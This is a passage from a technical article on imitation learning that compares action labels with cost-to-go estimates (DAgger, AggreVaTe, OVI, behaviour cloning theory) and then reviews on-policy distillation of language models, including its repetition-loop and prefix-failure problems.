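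Hidden information does not always create a large gap. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, trained simulated walking robots to act from camera images by copying experts that could read the exact state. A single image doesn't show speed, but a few consecutive images nearly determine it. With predictable dynamics, DAgger matched or beat reinforcement learning on all three tasks and took less time. When Song and colleagues added random noise to the motors, reinforcement learning did better at the higher noise levels. One explanation, from their theory, is that past images help determine the current state only if the state changes predictably.

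### Three experts for one clinic

In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) varied what the expert knew while keeping the task fixed. A clinic with four physicians receives about 100 calls per session. Roughly a quarter are urgent, and these tend to come late. For each call, the program must assign the patient to a physician or turn the patient away. The penalty for turning a patient away is 200 if the patient is urgent and 50 otherwise, and the penalty for assigning a physician the patient did not prefer is a tenth as much. The program therefore has to reserve some capacity without knowing who will call.

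Gawas and colleagues trained the same small neural network on action labels from each of three experts. The first expert had access to every future call, the second planned for a single forecast, and the third sampled up to 30 possible futures at a time and chose the action with the lowest average cost across them. Each expert's labels came from 4,000 simulated sessions, and the networks were tested on 1,000 new ones.

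| Expert | Learner's cost, labels collected in one batch | Learner's cost, DAgger | Urgent patients turned away, DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every future call | 2,137 | 1,957 | 11.5% |
| Plans for one forecast | 1,962 | 1,943 | 11.5% |
| Averages over 30 futures | 1,679 | 1,674 | 6.0% |

The expert with perfect foresight had by far the lowest cost when it ran the clinic itself, 1,299 against 1,647 for the expert that averaged over 30 futures, but it was the worst one to copy. DAgger, which trains on the learner's own states, reduced the cost of the learner that copied it by 8.5%, but made a difference of less than 1% for the other two experts. This recovered some of the loss but did not give the learner the expert's knowledge of the future.

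The third expert calculates something very similar to Q̃. It assumes that everything becomes known after the current decision, computes the resulting cost in each sampled future, and averages these costs. This works well at the clinic because the calls arrive whatever the program decides, so the program gains nothing from an action like looking. The result suggests that averaging a clairvoyant expert's costs can be much better than copying its actions. However, the evidence is indirect because Gawas and colleagues trained every learner on labels rather than costs.

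### Changing what the expert knows

The most direct remedy is an expert that sees only what the learner sees. At the doors, this expert would look and then open the correct door. Its labels and its costs-to-go (0.1 for looking, 0.15 for waiting and 0.5 for opening a door immediately) would both teach the learner to do the same. But such an expert often takes a lot of computation. At the clinic, producing and training on one batch of labels took about 24 hours even with the approximate expert that averaged over 30 futures, compared with half an hour with the expert that had perfect foresight.

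A less demanding option is to keep the clairvoyant expert but make its behaviour easier to copy. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) trains the expert on a representation that it shares with the learner and that hides the expert's private information. The method outperformed strong baselines in two environments designed to expose the imitation gap. *RAIL* (2026) also trains experts to suit what the learner can observe. Song and colleagues trained their experts with extra motor noise to make them act similarly in similar states. Learners that had to cope with moderate noise did better when they copied experts trained with more noise than the learners faced. The improvement was substantial for a humanoid robot and modest for a dog-like one.

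Language models can have the same problem when the expert is a model that has been shown the solution. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) compared showing the expert the full solution with showing it only part. The full solution helped most over spans of 256 to 512 tokens, but over longer spans it made the results up to 9.1% worse.

### Using the learner's history or a task reward

Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, keep the clairvoyant expert and give the learner a memory of its own attempts. Suppose a prize is hidden behind one of three doors and the learner can try again after a mistake. It first opens a door at random. The training data then pair each failed attempt with the expert's action for the same hidden prize, and that action never opens the door that just failed. The learner therefore stops repeating failed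 doors, and after two failures it opens the remaining one. Across eleven environments, the method earned about twice the return of the baselines for the same amount of exploration. In robot manipulation, it needed about a hundredth as many interactions as reinforcement learning.

This does not solve the two-door problem, where opening the wrong door ends the task and the expert never looks. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that the learner cannot discover ways of gathering information that the expert does not use.

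Weihs and colleagues add the missing incentive through the task reward. Their method, ADVISOR, trains a second policy purely to imitate the expert from the learner's observations. Where this policy matches the expert, the learner imitates too, and elsewhere it relies mainly on reinforcement learning. The weight on imitation in a state is

w = e^(−αd)

where d is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the imitating policy's action probabilities are from the expert's, and α sets how quickly the weight falls. At the two doors, the imitating policy gives each door a probability of one half, so d is ln 2. With α = 5, the weight on imitation is only about 3%. Once the learner has looked, imitation is exact and the weight rises to 1.

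Weihs and colleagues tested ADVISOR on Poisoned Doors and on two navigation tasks in simulated homes, among others.

| Task | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning only | Other combinations of the two | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Doors, average reward | −0.59 | 0 | −0.17 | 1 |
| Reaching a given position, success | 76.7% | 79.0% | 78.2% | 88.2% |
| Finding a given type of object, success | 13.6% | 31.6% | 19.8% | 29.9% |

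On the object search, reinforcement learning alone had a slightly higher success rate than ADVISOR by the end of training. After a tenth of the training, ADVISOR's success rate was 22.7%, compared with 11.1% for reinforcement learning alone, so here the expert mostly saved training time.

Letting the learner finish some of the roll-outs, as LOLS does, also brings in the task's real costs, but it may not be enough. In the two-door task, suppose the learner waits nine times and then guesses, and that it finishes half the roll-outs. Waiting at the first step then has an average cost of 0.5. Looking has a cost of 0.1 if the learner already knows to open the door where it saw the prize. But if it ignores what it saw and goes back to waiting, looking has an average cost of 0.55, so the learner still chooses to wait.

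## Choosing between action labels and cost-to-go estimates

Weighting each mistake by its excess cost corrects the main fault of disagreement loss, but those costs are harder to obtain than action labels. Action labels are often good enough, and theory from the last few years has made it clearer when they are.

### The price of a label and of a cost

Suppose a task has 100 steps and ten possible actions. DAgger runs the learner once and gets an action label in each of the 100 states it visits. AggreVaTe runs the learner to a random step, tries one action and lets the expert finish, which takes about 50 more steps on average. That run yields the cost of only one of the ten actions in one state. Ross and Bagnell concede that this low yield can make any method based on cost-to-go impractical, and that DAgger is the more practical choice in many settings.

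| Data collected | Expert decisions |
|---|---|
| DAgger's labels for all 100 states of one run | 100 |
| The cost of one action in one state | about 50 |
| The cost of one action in each of 100 states | about 5,000 |
| The cost of all ten actions in each of 100 states | about 50,000 |

The last figure is 10 × (99 + 98 + … + 0) = 49,500. It grows with the square of the horizon, so a task of 1,000 steps would take about five million expert decisions. To evaluate 20 seconds of the learner's driving, a human expert steering five times a second, as in Super Tux Kart, would need nearly three hours to make 50,000 decisions.

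The cost-to-go is quick to compute when it has a formula, as it does for some parsers and for edit distance. A value network is just as quick, but any errors in its predictions carry over into the costs.

It also helps if the simulator can quickly return to a saved state, because the learner then has to make its run only once and the roll-outs from all 100 states can run in parallel. A fast program can make 50,000 decisions with little trouble, but a planner that needs a tenth of a second per decision takes about 83 minutes of computing, with or without resets. Where mistakes are easy to repair, a roll-out can also stop as soon as it rejoins the path the expert would have taken, because the costs from there on are the same. If that takes five steps, the 50,000 decisions fall to about 5,000.

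### When recordings are enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that learning from recorded expert runs, the easiest signal to collect, can work as well as interacting with the expert. The main condition is that the policy class contains the expert's policy.

Their argument concerns whole runs instead of single steps. Let p be the probability that a run contains at least one disagreement. If the expert is deterministic, p is the same for the expert's runs as for the learner's, since the two behave identically until the first disagreement. If a run can cost at most R, then

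J(π) ≤ J(π*) + Rp

With enough recorded runs, the cloned policy will probably disagree with the expert in only a small share p of runs. In the simplest case, every policy in Π is deterministic and cloning picks one that matches all the actions in n recorded runs. A policy that disagrees with the expert in a share p of runs has a (1−p)ⁿ chance of matching them all. With a million policies and 1,000 runs, the chance that any policy with p above 1.7% does so is below 5%. If none does, the extra cost is at most 0.017R, however many steps a run has. Foster and colleagues prove a looser bound of the same form for the logarithmic loss, which is used in maximum likelihood training. With probability 1 − δ, the extra cost is at most 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n. This bound also covers learners that choose actions at random.

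The older bound of T²ε is still correct, because a learner that errs at rate ε per step can have a p as high as Tε, and R can be as high as T. But the recordings limit p directly, so deriving the bound from the per-step error rate makes it a factor of T looser than necessary.

Interaction cannot improve on this in general. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two policies, in which no mistake has an excess cost above 1. Every learner, interactive or not, has an extra cost of at least the order of T/n for one of the two possible experts. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the horizon once they scaled rewards to a fixed total. The shortfall did grow in a task that required closing strings of brackets in the right order, where longer strings require a more complex expert.

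The result has exceptions that matter in practice. If each step has its own policy, as in Forward training, ln|Π| itself grows with T and interaction helps again. If the expert's policy is stochastic, the error can shrink no faster than 1/√n, even for interactive learners. And if the best policy in Π still disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε on the expert's states, cloning can incur additional error on the order of RTε that more data cannot remove.

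The same paper contains a rare proof that cost-to-go estimates can be more useful than action labels. Earlier theory had shown only that AggreVaTe is no worse than DAgger. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's behaviour is random and very complicated, but its cost-to-go is easy to act on. AggreVaTe reaches the expert's task cost after a few runs. A learner restricted to policies in Π that gets only action labels needs a number of runs that grows with the complexity of the expert, and so does one that gets costs only for the states in the expert's recordings. The gap can be arbitrarily large. The task is artificial, but it suggests that cost-to-go estimates are worth collecting when the expert's choices are complicated and their consequences are simple.

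### Paying per label

Foster and colleagues count whole runs, but a user who pays an expert by the hour may prefer to count labelled states. Li and Zhang (2024) redo the comparison that way in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*. Their version of DAgger labels one random state from each of the learner's runs and updates the policy before the next run. If a label on request costs C times as much as a recorded state-action pair, their guarantee is better than cloning's when C is well below R/u, where u is again the largest excess cost of any action.

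With 100 steps that cost at most 1 each, R is 100. If a mistake adds at most 5, R/u is 20, so a label is worth buying at three times the price of a recorded pair. For the car by the ditch, R and u are both 8 over ten steps, so the ratio is 1 and the theory gives no reason to pay extra for labels.

DAgger labels 100 states per run and AggreVaTe labels one, but this ratio somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. The policy cannot change between the labels of a single run, and in Li and Zhang's analysis, having the expert label whole runs loses a factor of T. When the learner's runs are easy to generate and the expert's time is scarce, it makes sense to spread the labels over many runs.

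In 1,000-step runs on four simulated robots, this method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, but it gained little on the easier tasks. Li and Zhang also give a version for users who already have recordings. It discards every policy that contradicts the recordings before collecting any labels, and its guarantee is not much worse than the guarantee from using only the better of the two sources, recordings or labels.

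### When the expert's actions are noisy

Both comparisons assume that the expert's recorded actions are the ones worth copying. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead suppose that another action replaces the right one with probability η at each step. The learner's goal is to do as well as the expert would have done without these replacements.

Recordings then become almost useless for long tasks. If 20% of the actions are wrong, only about one in five billion 100-step runs has no wrong actions. After a wrong action, the recording may continue in states that the clean expert would never visit, so the later parts of the clean expert's route rarely appear in the data. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of recordings must grow like (1−η)^(−T), even if the learner knows exactly how the noise works.

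An interactive learner avoids this because it chooses its own actions. Once it has learned the first 50 steps, it can go to step 51 and ask the expert there, and the answer is right 80% of the time. The number of rounds it needs grows at most with T². If the clean expert is deterministic, the bound does not depend on the horizon, even when the learner knows nothing about the noise, provided wrong actions are not too frequent or too concentrated on one alternative.

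In the experiments, querying the expert on the learner's own states was not enough. The learner had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. The expert had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token and wrote random tokens from then on. Sriraman and colleagues tested two versions of their method, NAIL, in which the learner always writes its most likely token while collecting data, and both reached perfect accuracy. Cloning learned nothing from more than a million expert interactions, and standard on-policy distillation didn't either. This distillation method is a relative of DAgger for language models in which the learner samples its tokens at random. When the expert didn't make these errors, most of the methods worked and cloning learned fastest.

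### OVI

The condition most likely to fail is that the policy class contains the expert. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that may be too small to represent the expert's policy but can represent its cost-to-go. Its method, OVI (on-policy value-based imitation learning), uses the same action labels as DAgger, without any cost observations.

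Labels alone do not determine costs, so OVI starts from a set 𝒬 of candidate cost-to-go functions that includes the true one, Q*. By the performance difference lemma, the learner's extra task cost is the sum of its excess costs under Q*. Nobody knows which candidate is Q*, but the extra cost cannot exceed the sum under the least favourable candidates:

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ the sum over t of the maximum over Q in 𝒬 of E[Q(s, learner's action) − Q(s, expert's action)]

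where the states come from the learner's own runs at step t. A policy that keeps the right-hand side small does nearly as well as the expert, whichever candidate is true. Viano and colleagues find one by setting two players against each other, one choosing the candidate and the other the policy. Their paper uses rewards; with costs, the procedure is:

1. Take the steps of the task in order, starting with t = 1.
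2. Run the policies already learned for steps 1 to t−1, many times over, and ask the expert for its action in each state reached at step t.
3. Begin with a policy for step t that picks every action with equal probability.
4. Find the candidate Q under which this policy looks worst compared with the expert's actions.
5. Multiply the probability of each action by e^(−ηQ(s,a)), where η is a step size, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
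6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 a total of K times, and use the average of the K policies for step t.

Learning one step at a time, as Forward training does, keeps the states at step t fixed while the two players compete over them.

### Matching the expert's cost without its behaviour

Suppose a road splits around a traffic island. Passing on either side is equally good, but going straight hits the island. The expert picks a side using a complicated rule based on which of ten advertising screens are on. Viano and colleagues analyse a task with this structure. More than 2¹⁰¹³ such rules send the expert left exactly half the time, and a policy class that is sure to contain the expert has to include them all. The cost-to-go is the same under every rule, say 0 for left, 0 for right and 1 for straight.

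OVI starts by giving each action a probability of one third. Under the candidate above, this policy does worse than the expert because it hits the island a third of the time and the expert never does. With η = 1, one update lowers the probability of going straight to about 16%, and five updates lower it to 0.3%. Left and right have equal costs, so their probabilities stay equal. The average policy over 50 iterations hits the island about 1.2% of the time and otherwise picks a side at random. It disagrees with the expert on half its visits, but these disagreements add almost no cost. DAgger would keep trying to learn the rule for the screens.

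Viano and colleagues measured the same effect in a small artificial task with a huge number of equally good policies. OVI's task cost approached the expert's much faster than DAgger's did. However, the statistical distance from the expert's runs fell steadily for DAgger and did not shrink for OVI, so anyone tracking training by disagreement with the expert would have wrongly concluded that OVI was learning nothing.

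OVI's knowledge of costs comes from the choice of 𝒬. If 𝒬 also contained a function that assigned a cost of 1 to passing the island on the other side from the expert, OVI would have to learn the rule for the screens. OVI also would not help the delivery robot that cannot see whether the gate is locked, because the action labels do not show which mistake causes the longer delay. AggreVaTe observes the delays and therefore goes left. With OVI, if 𝒬 allows any cost for each direction, the only policy that looks no worse than the expert under every candidate function is to go each way as often as the expert does.

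### How many queries OVI needs, and why it needs them

To come within ε of the expert's task cost with probability 1 − δ, OVI needs a number of expert queries of at most the order of

T⁵ × Q_max⁴ × ln|A| × ln(|𝒬|/δ) / ε⁴

leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. The size of the policy class does not appear, only that of 𝒬. Otherwise the bound is weak. Halving ε multiplies it by 16, and even with T = 10, Q_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, the factors before the logarithms come to a billion. A variant called OVI+ reuses the expert's labels and collects new runs of the learner instead, which reduces the number of queries to the order of T³Q_max² ln(|𝒬|/δ)/ε². A further variant also needs fewer runs of the learner, but it has to keep a separate weight for every candidate in a finite list that stands in for 𝒬, which is impractical for neural networks.

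Viano and colleagues also prove that recordings cannot replace the queries. In the example of the car by the ditch, a learner that chooses by cost-to-go will often end up at the edge, because steering right in the centre has no higher cost-to-go than going straight. Suppose the learner has two candidates, one in which steering left saves a car at the edge and one in which going straight does. The expert's recordings show only the centre, so any number of them would fit both candidates equally well, while a single label at the edge would be enough to tell the candidates apart.

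Cloning would work well enough in a task this small, since it could learn that the expert always goes straight in the centre. The general proof therefore uses a two-step task with many possible starting states, and it covers every method that learns from recordings alone. With X starting states, such a method needs at least on the order of X/ε recorded runs, even when 𝒬 contains just two functions.

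Knowing the cost of each step does not help enough either. The learner can tell which states are good but not which actions lead to them, and the number of rounds again grows with the number of states, this time even for interactive learners.

| What the learner can represent | From recordings | With queries on its own states |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of each single step | Not efficiently | Not efficiently |
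| The expert's cost-to-go | Not efficiently | Yes, with OVI |
| The expert's policy | Yes, with cloning | Yes, with DAgger |

These are worst cases. If the expert's runs cover the states a learner might reach, recordings are enough for the middle row too, but Viano and colleagues do not consider this condition easy to meet in practice.

### OVI on four control tasks

The experiments used four tasks from the Gymnasium library. Sun and colleagues tested AggreVaTeD on two of them, CartPole (pole balancing) and Acrobot (a pendulum task). The other two were Pendulum, a swing-up task with a single joint, and LunarLander, in which the policy lands a spacecraft. Each expert was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning. The learners also had two hidden layers, with widths of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. CartPole has four inputs and two actions, so a network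 of width 64 has about 4,600 parameters and one of width 2 has 22.

DAgger and OVI each ran for ten rounds, and in each round the expert labelled states from one run of the learner. Behaviour cloning and SPOIL, a method that learns cost-to-go functions from recordings, used ten expert runs. Viano and colleagues ran every method with 50 random seeds.

With networks of width 64, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the networks shrank, while OVI had the best average at every size and still performed well at width 2. The reason for its advantage varied by task. On CartPole and Acrobot, the two methods that learn cost-to-go functions clearly beat the two that copy actions, and interaction made a visible difference only for the smallest networks. On Pendulum and LunarLander, the two interactive methods did better.

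The tested program differed slightly from the one in the theorem. It used one policy for all time steps, made 50 updates per round, and worked better when its training states included some from the expert's runs. It also trains a second network for the costs, so it has more parameters than DAgger at a given width. All the methods kept the settings that had worked best at width 64, and DAgger's performance might have dropped less with settings tuned for a tiny network. The experiments did not include AggreVaTe, which needs the costs that OVI does without. I read the result as good evidence that a small network can sometimes learn what matters about an expert it cannot copy, but not as evidence that OVI is better than DAgger in general.

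### A procedure for choosing

Most users will not know in advance whether their policy class contains the expert or how large u is, but they can find out by measuring a learner they have already trained. The following applies when the expert is deterministic and the task cost can be measured.

1. Train with DAgger until disagreement on the learner's own states stops falling. If the expert is available only as recordings, clone it.
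2. Run the learner and the expert from the same starting states. Record G, the average difference in task cost, and M, the average number of disagreements per run of the learner.
3. If G is acceptable, stop, whatever M is.
4. Otherwise divide G by M. By the performance difference lemma, the result is the average excess cost of a disagreement.
5. Pick about 50 disagreements at random. Return to each state and let the expert finish twice, once after the learner's action and once after its own. The difference in cost is a sample of the excess cost.
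6. Compare the average of these samples with G/M, and look at how unequal they are.

Suppose a learner disagrees with the expert 8 times in a 100-step run and its total cost is 12 higher than the expert's, an average excess of 1.5 per disagreement. Step 5 takes about 5,000 expert decisions, a tenth of the number needed to try every action along one run. If nearly all the samples are close to 1.5, weighting mistakes by cost would change little, and the money is better spent on a larger network or better inputs. If most are zero and a few are very large, the learner is making the wrong trade-offs, and weighting by cost should help.

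Step 6 guards against an unlucky sample. If one disagreement in 50 costs 75 and the others cost nothing, the average is still 1.5, but a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of the costly ones. The sample average would then be zero, which doesn't match G/M, so the user knows to keep looking, preferably in the runs with the highest task cost.

| What the measurements show | What to try |
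|---|---|
| Few disagreements on the expert's states, many on the learner's | Labels on the learner's own states |
| Persistent disagreements with similar excess costs | A larger policy class or better inputs |
| A few kinds of mistake cause most of the gap | Cost-to-go from a formula, a value network or roll-outs |
| The same, but nobody can collect enough costs for training | Rough penalties set by hand, or OVI |
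| Training on costs has stalled and the costly mistakes all happen in one place | Roll-outs that the learner sometimes finishes, so that it can learn to stay away |

If the expert gives different labels in states that look the same to the learner, that is a sign of information hidden from the learner. Hidden information can distort cost-to-go estimates as badly as it distorts action labels, so it is worth checking for before collecting those estimates.

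If cost-to-go estimates are the better choice, training can still begin with action labels. Ross and Bagnell suggest training a reasonable policy with DAgger and then refining it with AggreVaTe, for instance by further gradient steps, to reduce the number of resource-intensive AggreVaTe rounds. They did not test this, though Sun and colleagues did something similar when they used behaviour cloning to initialise the policies for their two robots.

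The measurements also show where to use the roll-outs. Comparing only the learner's action with the expert's at the 8 disagreements in each run takes about 800 expert decisions, versus 50,000 for every action in every state. In the other states, the action labels can stay in the loss so that the policy does not drift where it was already right. The refined policy may well disagree with the expert more often than the original policy does, so the choice between them should be based on task cost.

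## Distilling a language model from a stronger one

A language model writes a response one token at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. *Distillation* trains a learner model, the *student*, to behave like an expert model, the *teacher*, which is usually larger. In the simplest version, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. This is behaviour cloning, so an early mistake can leave the student continuing from text unlike any it trained on. On-policy distillation instead trains the student on text it wrote itself.

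### Scoring the student's own text

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives a procedure with four steps:

1. Let the student write a response to each prompt in a batch, and record the probability it gave to each token.
2. Run the teacher over each response to get the probability it would have given to the same token after the same text.
3. Score each token by ln π*(a|s) − ln π(a|s), where π is the student and π* is the teacher.
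4. Update the student so that tokens with positive scores become more likely and tokens with negative scores become less likely, then return to step 1 with new prompts.

Averaged over everything the student might write next in state s, and with the sign reversed, these scores give the *reverse KL divergence*:

KL(π ‖ π*) = Σₐ π(a|s) × ln(π(a|s) / π*(a|s))

Reverse KL is 0 when the student gives each token the same probability as the teacher does. *Forward* KL swaps the two models, so it averages over the teacher's choices instead of the student's.

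Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the scores with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The correct answer is 0 because the cubes melt, but the student adds them up. To simplify, suppose a response has only two tokens. The first is "Add" or "Melted", the second is "11" or "0", and the student has written "Add 11".

| Position | Token | Student | Teacher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
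| First | "Add" (written) | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.69 |
| First | "Melted" | 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.10 |
| Second, after "Add" | "11" (written) | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Second, after "Add" | "0" | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.69 |

The loss is 0.80 × 0.69 − 0.20 × 1.10, or about 0.33, at the first position and about 0.02 at the second. The update makes "Add" much less likely but barely changes "11", the wrong answer, because both models give 11 a high probability once the response has begun with "Add". The real response also drew penalties on the tokens that started a wrong line of reasoning, but not on the wrong final answer. Because the scores do not depend on whether the answer is correct, the penalties fall where the error began only if the teacher's predictions differ from the student's there, as they did here.

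Each score also affects only its own token. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives the gradient for whole responses, which adds the scores of all later tokens to each token's own score. "Add" would then get −0.75 instead of −0.69. Standard implementations leave out the later terms, and Thinking Machines Lab found that including them did not improve results. Even with those terms, the total would measure future disagreement with the teacher rather than future task cost.

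### How it differs from DAgger

Thinking Machines Lab cites DAgger as an inspiration for on-policy distillation. In both methods, the learner acts, the expert gives feedback on the states the learner reaches, and the learner trains on that feedback. But DAgger's expert names one action, while a teacher model can supply a probability for every possible next token. DAgger also retrains on the data from all rounds, whereas on-policy distillation usually takes a gradient step on the latest responses and then discards them. And if the teacher scores only the tokens the student wrote, the student may never learn what the teacher would have written. In the example, DAgger's label for the first position would be "Melted", a token the student writes in only one of five responses.

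*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) treats the source of the text and the direction of the KL divergence as separate choices. Forward KL on the student's text matches DAgger's training step, because the teacher's probabilities serve as labels. Reverse KL on the student's text gives standard on-policy distillation, which amounts to reinforcement learning with the score as an immediate reward.

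They compared the options by distilling Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters into one with 0.6 billion, on mathematics problems. Training on the student's text instead of the teacher's raised accuracy by 1.8 points on average, and by about 3.6 points when training used responses of up to 4,096 tokens. Reverse KL beat forward KL by about 2.5 points but made the student's responses less varied, which made it a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. In one comparison, the reverse-KL student fell from about 45% to 36% on the MATH500 test during reinforcement learning, while the forward-KL student, whose training was closer to DAgger, rose from about 40% to 45%.

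*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies DAgger, including its mixture of expert and learner, to language models that act over many turns. In one of the paper's data collection methods, the student begins a run and the teacher completes it, as in AggreVaTe.

### Current use

On-policy distillation is now a standard stage in training open-weight models. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with it, and Jiang and colleagues add DeepSeek-V4.

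On-policy distillation is attractive partly because it takes little compute. The teacher needs only one pass over each response, which can be incomplete. Thinking Machines Lab quotes results from Qwen3's developers on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Their starting model, which had already learned from a teacher's text, scored 55.0%. From that starting point, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

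In Miles, a training framework described by LMSYS (2026), developers can use the teacher's scores alone or add them to a task reward. In an initial experiment without a task reward, the student learned its teacher's shorter reasoning and performed as well as before.

### High agreement on bad text

A low reverse KL always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour, which is why Thinking Machines Lab called it "unhackable". But the teacher can also assign high probability to very bad text. Yu and colleagues found that students often fall into loops during training, in one case writing "I hope it is correct" 149 times. On a fixed set of prompts from DAPO-Math-17K, a collection of mathematics problems, the share of responses with loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after it.

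To test whether the teacher would break a loop, they took looping responses from the student, cut each one off 200 tokens after the repetition began, and let the teacher, Qwen3-8B, write the next 256 tokens. They counted the loop as continued if at least 80% of the eight-token sequences in the teacher's text already appeared in the last part of the student's. The teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases.

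A loop therefore has a low loss. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence by a factor of 63, and in one long loop the median KL divergence was 0.0004 per token. Suppose a response has 100 ordinary tokens with an average loss of 0.3, followed by 900 tokens of such a loop. The loop lowers the response's average loss to about 0.03, even though the response never reaches an answer.

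Each score affects only its own token, so the low average does not by itself draw the student into loops. But the scores inside a loop can reinforce it. If the teacher gives the next repeated token a probability of 0.95 and the student gives it 0.7, the score is +0.31 and the update makes repetition more likely. Yu and colleagues suspect that the student's text and the teacher's response to it interact in this general way, but they have not shown exactly how the loops spread.

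The damage depended on the pair of models. When Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the student averaged 6.9% on nine mathematics benchmarks both before and after distillation, while the teacher scored 36.6%. The student's average response grew from about 13,500 tokens to 22,400, and 65.5% of responses lacked a final answer in the required format. In another pair, where the two models made similar predictions from the start, distillation raised the student's score from 37.1% to 45.7%, close to the teacher's 49.2%.

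Training loss can also fall while accuracy gets worse. *Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-4B to teach Qwen3-1.7B on 904 problems that the student often failed. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but so did accuracy on AIME 2024. In three runs with one standard training program, accuracy changed by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. The same program raised a smaller student's accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2% on GSM8K, a set of easier problems, so a general fault in the program is unlikely.

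The evidence for the decline is weaker than the number of losses suggests. Yang and colleagues report that all eight of their configurations lost accuracy. If gains and losses were equally likely, all eight would change in the same direction with a probability of 0.0078. But one of the eight used rewards without a teacher, and another imitated reference solutions. For the five matched configurations alone, the probability is 0.063. With only 30 test problems, the original student's score varied between 40.0% and 46.7%. The result is good evidence that a falling loss does not guarantee progress, but it does not establish how much training on failed problems harms the student.

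A third problem affects *agents*, language models that carry out a task over many turns. In *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, Zhao and Yu (2026) studied household tasks in ALFWorld, shopping in WebShop and experiments in ScienceWorld, limiting each task to 30 turns, or 15 for WebShop. They picked the states where the untrained student's predictions differed most from the teacher's, then let the teacher take over from there.

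| Success from the same states | Student continues | Teacher takes over |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 39.9% | 44.2% |
| WebShop | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| ScienceWorld | 18.6% | 27.5% |

The teacher could do better than the student from these states, but training on its token probabilities did little to stop the student from delaying. Any single extra look or search is reasonable, so the teacher gives it a fair amount of probability each time, and the student eventually runs out of turns. After distillation, this still happened in about a third of the student's ALFWorld and ScienceWorld runs and more than half of its WebShop runs.

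### When the text already contains an error

Jiang and colleagues call a response a *prefix failure* if its opening part, or prefix, contains an error that rules out a correct solution unless the model retracts it. The teacher could then plausibly either continue in line with the mistake or write something like "Wait" and correct it.

With reverse KL, the student learns the second option very slowly. Suppose the teacher gives "Wait" and the mistaken continuation a probability of 0.5 each, while the student gives "Wait" 0.001 and so writes it about once in a thousand attempts. Averaged over attempts, the gradient with respect to the score that the network converts into the probability of "Wait" is about 0.007 for reverse KL, compared with 0.5 for forward KL. Yu and colleagues examined positions outside loops where the teacher's most likely token was not among the student's top 16, and found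 that the student gave that token a median probability of about 0.0002. With four attempts from the same state, 95.5% of these tokens had less than a 1% chance of appearing.

Even a teacher that would always correct the error is only giving advice on text the student has already finished. At the first position after the error, it recommends "Wait". At the next position, the text continues with what the student wrote instead, so the teacher may recommend "Wait" again. The student can learn from this that it should stop, but the training text never includes the correction that would follow "Wait".

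Teachers also become less reliable when they continue a student's text. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a teacher, Qwen3-4B, continue partial responses written by a student, Qwen3-4B-Base. The teacher solved 61.0% of problems from scratch, 28.9% when continuing from half of a response, and 22.4% when continuing from 90%. This test does not separate the effect of the student's errors from the effect of having less text left in which to recover. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, come closer by comparing correct and incorrect responses. Their teacher is the same model as the student, with a reference solution added to its prompt. Even with the solution, its accuracy fell as it continued from longer parts of incorrect responses, but it stayed roughly stable on correct ones.

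The cliff argument, in which the expert is easy to copy once the car has gone over the edge, fits repetition loops well. It also fits a wrong final answer that follows predictably from an earlier error, but it fits other prefix failures less well. After the fall, all actions have the same cost-to-go, whereas a model that has made a mistake can usually still retract it, so "Wait" may have a much lower cost-to-go than carrying on. The teacher and student may also disagree strongly at that point. Unlike the driving expert after the fall, a teacher that continues a loop is choosing badly, since the damage becomes permanent only when the response reaches its length limit.

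### Changing the text, the teacher or the weights

One remedy, from Jiang and colleagues, is to have the teacher revise the student's complete response, then apply the usual loss along the revised version. The training text then includes what follows a correction, though the student did not generate all of it. This method gave the best average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and mixed results on programming.

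They also tested the method with the same model as teacher and student. After training, Qwen3-8B solved 9 of 23 AMOBench questions that it had previously failed in all 16 attempts, nearly twice as many as with the best competing distillation method. Some of these successes may be luck. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, it has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts and a 56% chance of solving it at least once in the next 16. But the same luck would have helped the competing method.

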